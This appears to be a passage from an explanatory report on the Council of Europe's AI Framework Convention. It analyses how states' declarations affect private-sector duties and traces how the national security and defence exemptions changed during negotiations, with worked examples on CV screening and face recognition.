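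The law will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government also plans guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments, and has already published a guide to help companies and associations write their own AI codes of conduct. An advisory board chaired by a government minister discussed such measures in February 2026, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

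Switzerland considered both a minimal approach, with stronger obligations for the state than for companies, and a more comprehensive one, according to the law firm CMS in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. Its current plans could fit either type of declaration, depending on how far the binding rules extend to companies. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Switzerland sets its course on AI legislation*, self-regulation alone would probably fall short of the Convention's requirements, but many private dealings, such as the sale of a robotic lawnmower that misses part of the lawn, would remain outside the treaty anyway because they do not affect fundamental rights.

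### One CV-screening tool, two employers

Recruitment affects fundamental rights, and the Explanatory Report lists it among the uses of AI that governments should consider. Suppose a public job agency and a private employer use the same tool to rank CVs, and it unfairly gives women lower scores. Suppose also that their country has ratified the Convention and that the Convention is in force.

The job agency falls under Article 3(1)(a), whatever the country has declared. The state must have measures to prevent discrimination and to identify and reduce the tool's risks. If the tool could significantly affect applicants' rights, the state must also ensure that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and complain to an authority. The same applies if the agency hires a recruitment company to run the tool. These duties contain qualifications such as "where appropriate".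 The applicant would normally rely on the national law that implements the duties, not on the Convention.

For the private employer, the result depends on the declaration:

| Declaration | What the state must do about the private employer |
|---|---|
| Apply the chapters, as Norway chose | Meet the same treaty obligations as for the job agency, although the national rules may differ |
| Apply the chapters through the AI Act, as the EU chose | Meet those obligations through the Act and other EU law, including its rules on discrimination and data protection |
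| Take other measures, as Ukraine chose | Address the risk of discrimination, possibly through guidance or a voluntary code, with no specific duty under the Convention to provide a complaints procedure |
| No declaration | Still address the risk, while breaching the duty to announce how it will do so |

In the EU, the AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, so the employer would have specific duties once those rules apply. Elsewhere, the applicant might depend largely on older laws, which can leave gaps. Swiss data protection law, for example, already requires impact assessments for high-risk processing, but *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), by Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice, concludes that these would not satisfy the Convention by themselves. One reason is that the law does not directly cover discrimination, especially in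 the private sector. A private company can also avoid consulting the data protection commissioner about a remaining high risk if it has consulted its own data protection adviser, and the office notes that such consultations are very rare in practice.

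## Does the adopted treaty exempt national security and defence?

The adopted treaty exempts both national security and defence. A state need not apply the Convention to AI activities related to its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. National defence is outside the Convention's scope, without any such condition.

### Four options for security and one for defence

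The treaty's drafts differed on national security and defence. The January 2023 version expressly excluded AI used for national defence, according to the academic commentary *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. Six months later, the article on scope in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentioned neither field. Under this draft, states could restrict the treaty's principles on grounds of security or defence only where their domestic law and international obligations already allowed it. However, the chair had written these passages with the secretariat's help, and the CAI had not yet discussed them.

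When it did so in October 2023, delegations considered "exemptions, exceptions or limitations" for national security, as the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records. They also discussed whether the treaty had to reflect the limits that the organisation's Statute places on military matters. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), published that December, offered four options for security and a single proposal for defence:

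| Proposal | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Security, Option A | A state need not apply the Convention to AI that protects "essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | The activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes |
| Security, Option A2 | Much the same as Option A, with the mention of intelligence in square brackets | The activities comply with international law, including human rights law |
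| Security, Option B | The Convention does not limit measures that a state "determines are necessary" for its national security | The measures are consistent with the state's obligations under international law |
| Security, Option C | A state may restrict the Convention's provisions where AI activities are necessary to protect essential national security interests | The activities comply with international law, including human rights law |
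| Defence | The Convention does not apply to AI used for purposes pertaining to national defence | None |

The word "blanket" in the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* fits the defence proposal exactly, but it fits the four security options less well because they all required compliance with international law. Options A and A2 came closest to a blanket exemption, since a government could have excluded the whole field of national security without showing that any particular use of AI needed an exemption. Option B would have let each government judge what was necessary, which might have had a similar result.

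Option C allowed only necessary restrictions, so it was not a blanket exemption, and the letter's signatories could have endorsed it without giving up their demand. The amendment Ævarsdóttir (2024) later proposed to the Parliamentary Assembly in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* closely followed Option C and extended it to defence.

### How the security clause changed

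The negotiators chose something closer to Option A. Under Article 3(2) of the adopted treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. This is on the understanding that the activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which went to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March, contains the same wording, so the changes date from the last three months of the talks.

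Option A already referred to both international law and democratic institutions, so neither reference can have resulted from the open letter. If civil society did secure this language, as an interviewee told Hoxtell, it did so before the letter.

Governments have not explained why they changed the rest. Stoyanova notes that their negotiating positions remain confidential, although lawyers can use the published drafts as supplementary evidence of what a treaty means. The effects below are therefore inferences from the wording, except where the Explanatory Report addresses the point.

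First, the word "essential" in Option A was dropped, so Article 3(2) covers national security interests of any importance. The required connection to those interests also became looser, changing from AI systems used "to protect" them to activities "related to the protection of" them. A government could therefore more easily argue that supporting work, such as testing software for a security agency, qualifies.

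The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, however, limits the exemption to activities "if and insofar" as they relate to national security. The Convention still covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. But the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a company working for an intelligence service can also benefit from it. Neither the treaty nor the report defines national security, so governments have considerable room to decide what the exemption covers.

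Dropping the mention of foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence probably matters less, because these were only examples and are obvious ways of protecting national security. A lawyer could argue that intelligence agencies now have to show a connection to national security each time. But a government could equally argue that the shorter text treats domestic intelligence no differently from foreign intelligence.

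The most important change may be that "with the understanding that" replaced "if". Under Option A, compliance with international law was a condition of the exemption. If an intelligence service had used AI for unlawful surveillance, the state would have lost the exemption for that activity, and the Convention's duties would have applied. An "understanding" reads more like a shared assumption. The unlawful surveillance would still breach other treaties, but it is doubtful that the breach would make the Convention apply.

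The Explanatory Report uses firmer language. Security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, and any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. Where the state's existing obligations require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The European Commission read the clause similarly in its proposal for the EU to join, reproduced by EU Monitor, writing that security activities must "in any case" be consistent with human rights law. Neither document explains what happens under the Convention if security activities do not comply. Parties also have no duty to report on the matter, because the reporting article covers only what they do under Article 3(1), on public authorities and private companies.

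Option A required respect for "democratic institutions and processes" in general, but Article 3(2) refers to a party's own, a smaller change that has attracted little comment. An intelligence operation that used AI to interfere in a foreign election would not obviously conflict with this wording, though it could still violate international law.

Babická and Giacomin call the result a blanket exemption and expect that some states may use it to avoid their human rights obligations. ECNL likewise objected in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that states could exclude all AI designed, developed or deployed to protect national security. The term "blanket exemption" is a little too strong for the text, which does refer to international law, but it describes how the clause is likely to work, because a government does not have to justify the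 exemption case by case.

### The defence clause

Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the Convention's scope. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters took this wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute. They added no understanding about international law, although the report notes that international law still covers military AI.

The adopted wording may also be broader than the December 2023 proposal. The proposal depended on what an AI system was used for, whereas the adopted clause depends on whether the matter relates to defence. Software that ranks applicants for an army's office jobs does not clearly serve a defence purpose, but a government might call it a matter relating to defence. Babická and Giacomin interpret the Statute's exclusion as covering matters such as weapons, alliances, military spending and the conduct of operations.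 Under that interpretation, the Convention would probably still cover the software.

They also worry about military technology that is later put to civilian use. If a police force adopts a system that an army developed, the Convention applies to the police. But it would not have required the army to assess or document the system's risks during development, so the police might have little information about those risks.

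### What still binds a state

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which still binds every Council of Europe member, has no general exception for national security. A government may restrict certain rights, including privacy, free expression and free assembly, to protect national security, but only under a law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights reviews whether a restriction is proportionate. Babická and Giacomin acknowledge that the Court has not always been consistent and has sometimes given governments wide discretion in terrorism cases.

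The ECHR covers defence too. Article 15 lets states derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of their obligations in wartime, which would make little sense if the treaty did not apply to war.

States outside the Council of Europe must comply with the other treaties they have joined. The main one is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that also allows restrictions for national security under certain conditions. The American Convention on Human Rights binds some Latin American countries.

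The exemptions matter even though the Explanatory Report describes the AI Convention as a way of carrying out existing human rights obligations, not as a source of new ones. That description could support an argument that people lose little through the exemptions, but the Convention is useful because of its practical duties, such as documenting how an AI system is used. Someone who never learns that an algorithm flagged them as a threat will find it hard to bring a case under any human rights treaty.

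### Limits instead of exemptions

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) had proposed an alternative in 2023. In CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, it argued that the new treaty should follow the ECHR, which treats national security as a possible reason to limit a right and not as a field beyond the treaty's reach. The AI Convention would protect the same rights as the ECHR, so CINGO saw no justification for a wider exception. It proposed two solutions:

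- leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it against human rights under existing treaties;
- mention it only as a ground for restrictions that are clearly established by law, necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

Seven other observers at the talks endorsed the paper, according to ECNL, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials.

CINGO also anticipated the reply that the ECHR would apply anyway. It pointed out that the ECHR does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan or other countries outside the Council of Europe, and that the AI Convention was meant to attract such countries. The adopted clause only partly meets this objection because it refers to "applicable" international law, which means the obligations each state already has. A country that has accepted few human rights obligations therefore takes on few under the clause,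 whereas CINGO's second solution would have set the same test for every country.

Amnesty International, which did not sign the open letter, made a similar argument after the negotiators had finished. Its *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), dated 11 April, asked both bodies to replace the security exemption with case-by-case exceptions that are lawful, pursue a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. Amnesty cited its research on European counter-terrorism laws, which in its view had given governments growing and unchecked powers.

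On defence, Amnesty International quoted Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. She had warned in March 2023 that excluding defence would make the treaty "irrelevant to the human rights concerns" that mattered most in the region. Amnesty wanted the treaty to:

- ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control;
- ban autonomous weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control;
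- regulate all other autonomous weapons;
- require meaningful human control over the use of force.

These demands went much further than the letter. They would have turned part of a human rights treaty into an arms control agreement, and governments could easily have answered that the Council of Europe was the wrong place to negotiate one.

### The case for exemption

That answer relies on the Statute's exclusion of national defence. Babická and Giacomin reply that the Statute also makes the organisation responsible for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that these values matter in defence too. The ECHR supports their argument, since it is a Council of Europe treaty and covers armed forces. The Statute is therefore a good reason for the Council of Europe not to regulate weapons or military strategy, but a weaker reason to exclude all defence matters, including how an army treats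 civilians or its own staff.

EU governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

Amnesty responded by citing a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that governments may define their own essential security interests, but that a measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is national security. The judgment weakens the claim that EU law left governments no choice, but it does not show that an explicit exclusion is unlawful. The governments also had a practical reason to want an exclusion, because without one the Convention could have imposed stricter rules on security AI than their own AI Act did.

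### The EU's silence in the Conference of the Parties

EU governments repeated their position when they approved ratification in April 2026. In recital 4 of Decision 2026/1080, the Council of the European Union described national security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". This goes further than Article 3(2), which only frees a party from having to apply the Convention to those activities. The recital also omits the understanding about international law that the Commission had included in its proposal.

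The recital then compares the Convention with the AI Act, which excludes AI systems that companies sell or agencies use "exclusively for national security purposes". As written, this test is stricter than the Convention's, because an activity can relate to national security without serving it exclusively.

Finally, in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security activities. This guidance appears in a recital, not in the decision's four operative articles. But the Commission will find it hard to ignore, because EU governments also want a say in every position it takes at the Conference.

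The instruction could have a considerable effect because the Conference can recommend how to interpret the Convention, which makes it the natural place to discuss what counts as national security or what the "understanding" requires. EU countries will not be parties themselves, so nobody in the Conference would speak for them on these questions. The EU could not argue for either a narrow or a broad interpretation.

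### One face-recognition system, three users

Suppose the Convention is in force and a Council of Europe member outside the EU has ratified it. The country's border police, intelligence service and army all use the same face-recognition system.

| User | Does the Convention apply? | What else applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Border police, checking travellers | Yes, because they are a public authority | The ECHR and national law |
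| Intelligence service, following suspects | Only if the state chooses to apply it | The ECHR and national law |
| Army, guarding a military base | No | The ECHR, subject to any wartime derogation, national law and other international law |

If a border control system wrongly matches a traveller to a wanted person, the state owes the traveller the same protection it owes an applicant to a public job agency, including enough information to contest the match and a way to complain. The Explanatory Report lists border control among the areas that governments should consider, though it lets them account for the special features of such work.

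Someone wrongly identified by the intelligence service has none of these guarantees under the Convention. They could still argue before a national court, and eventually the European Court of Human Rights, that the surveillance violated their right to privacy. The court would ask whether the surveillance had a legal basis and was necessary. Someone misidentified by the army could make a similar argument, unless the state had lawfully suspended the relevant right.

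In an EU country, the AI Act would cover the border police but not systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The ECHR would apply to all three users there too.

The categories are harder to separate in practice. The border police might search for names on a watchlist from the intelligence service. The government could claim the security exemption for that search, while the Convention still governed ordinary passport checks on the same cameras. Soldiers might also help to check passports during a busy period. Article 3(4) excludes only matters of defence, so the Convention should apply to those checks, but a government that described border control as national defence could dispute this.
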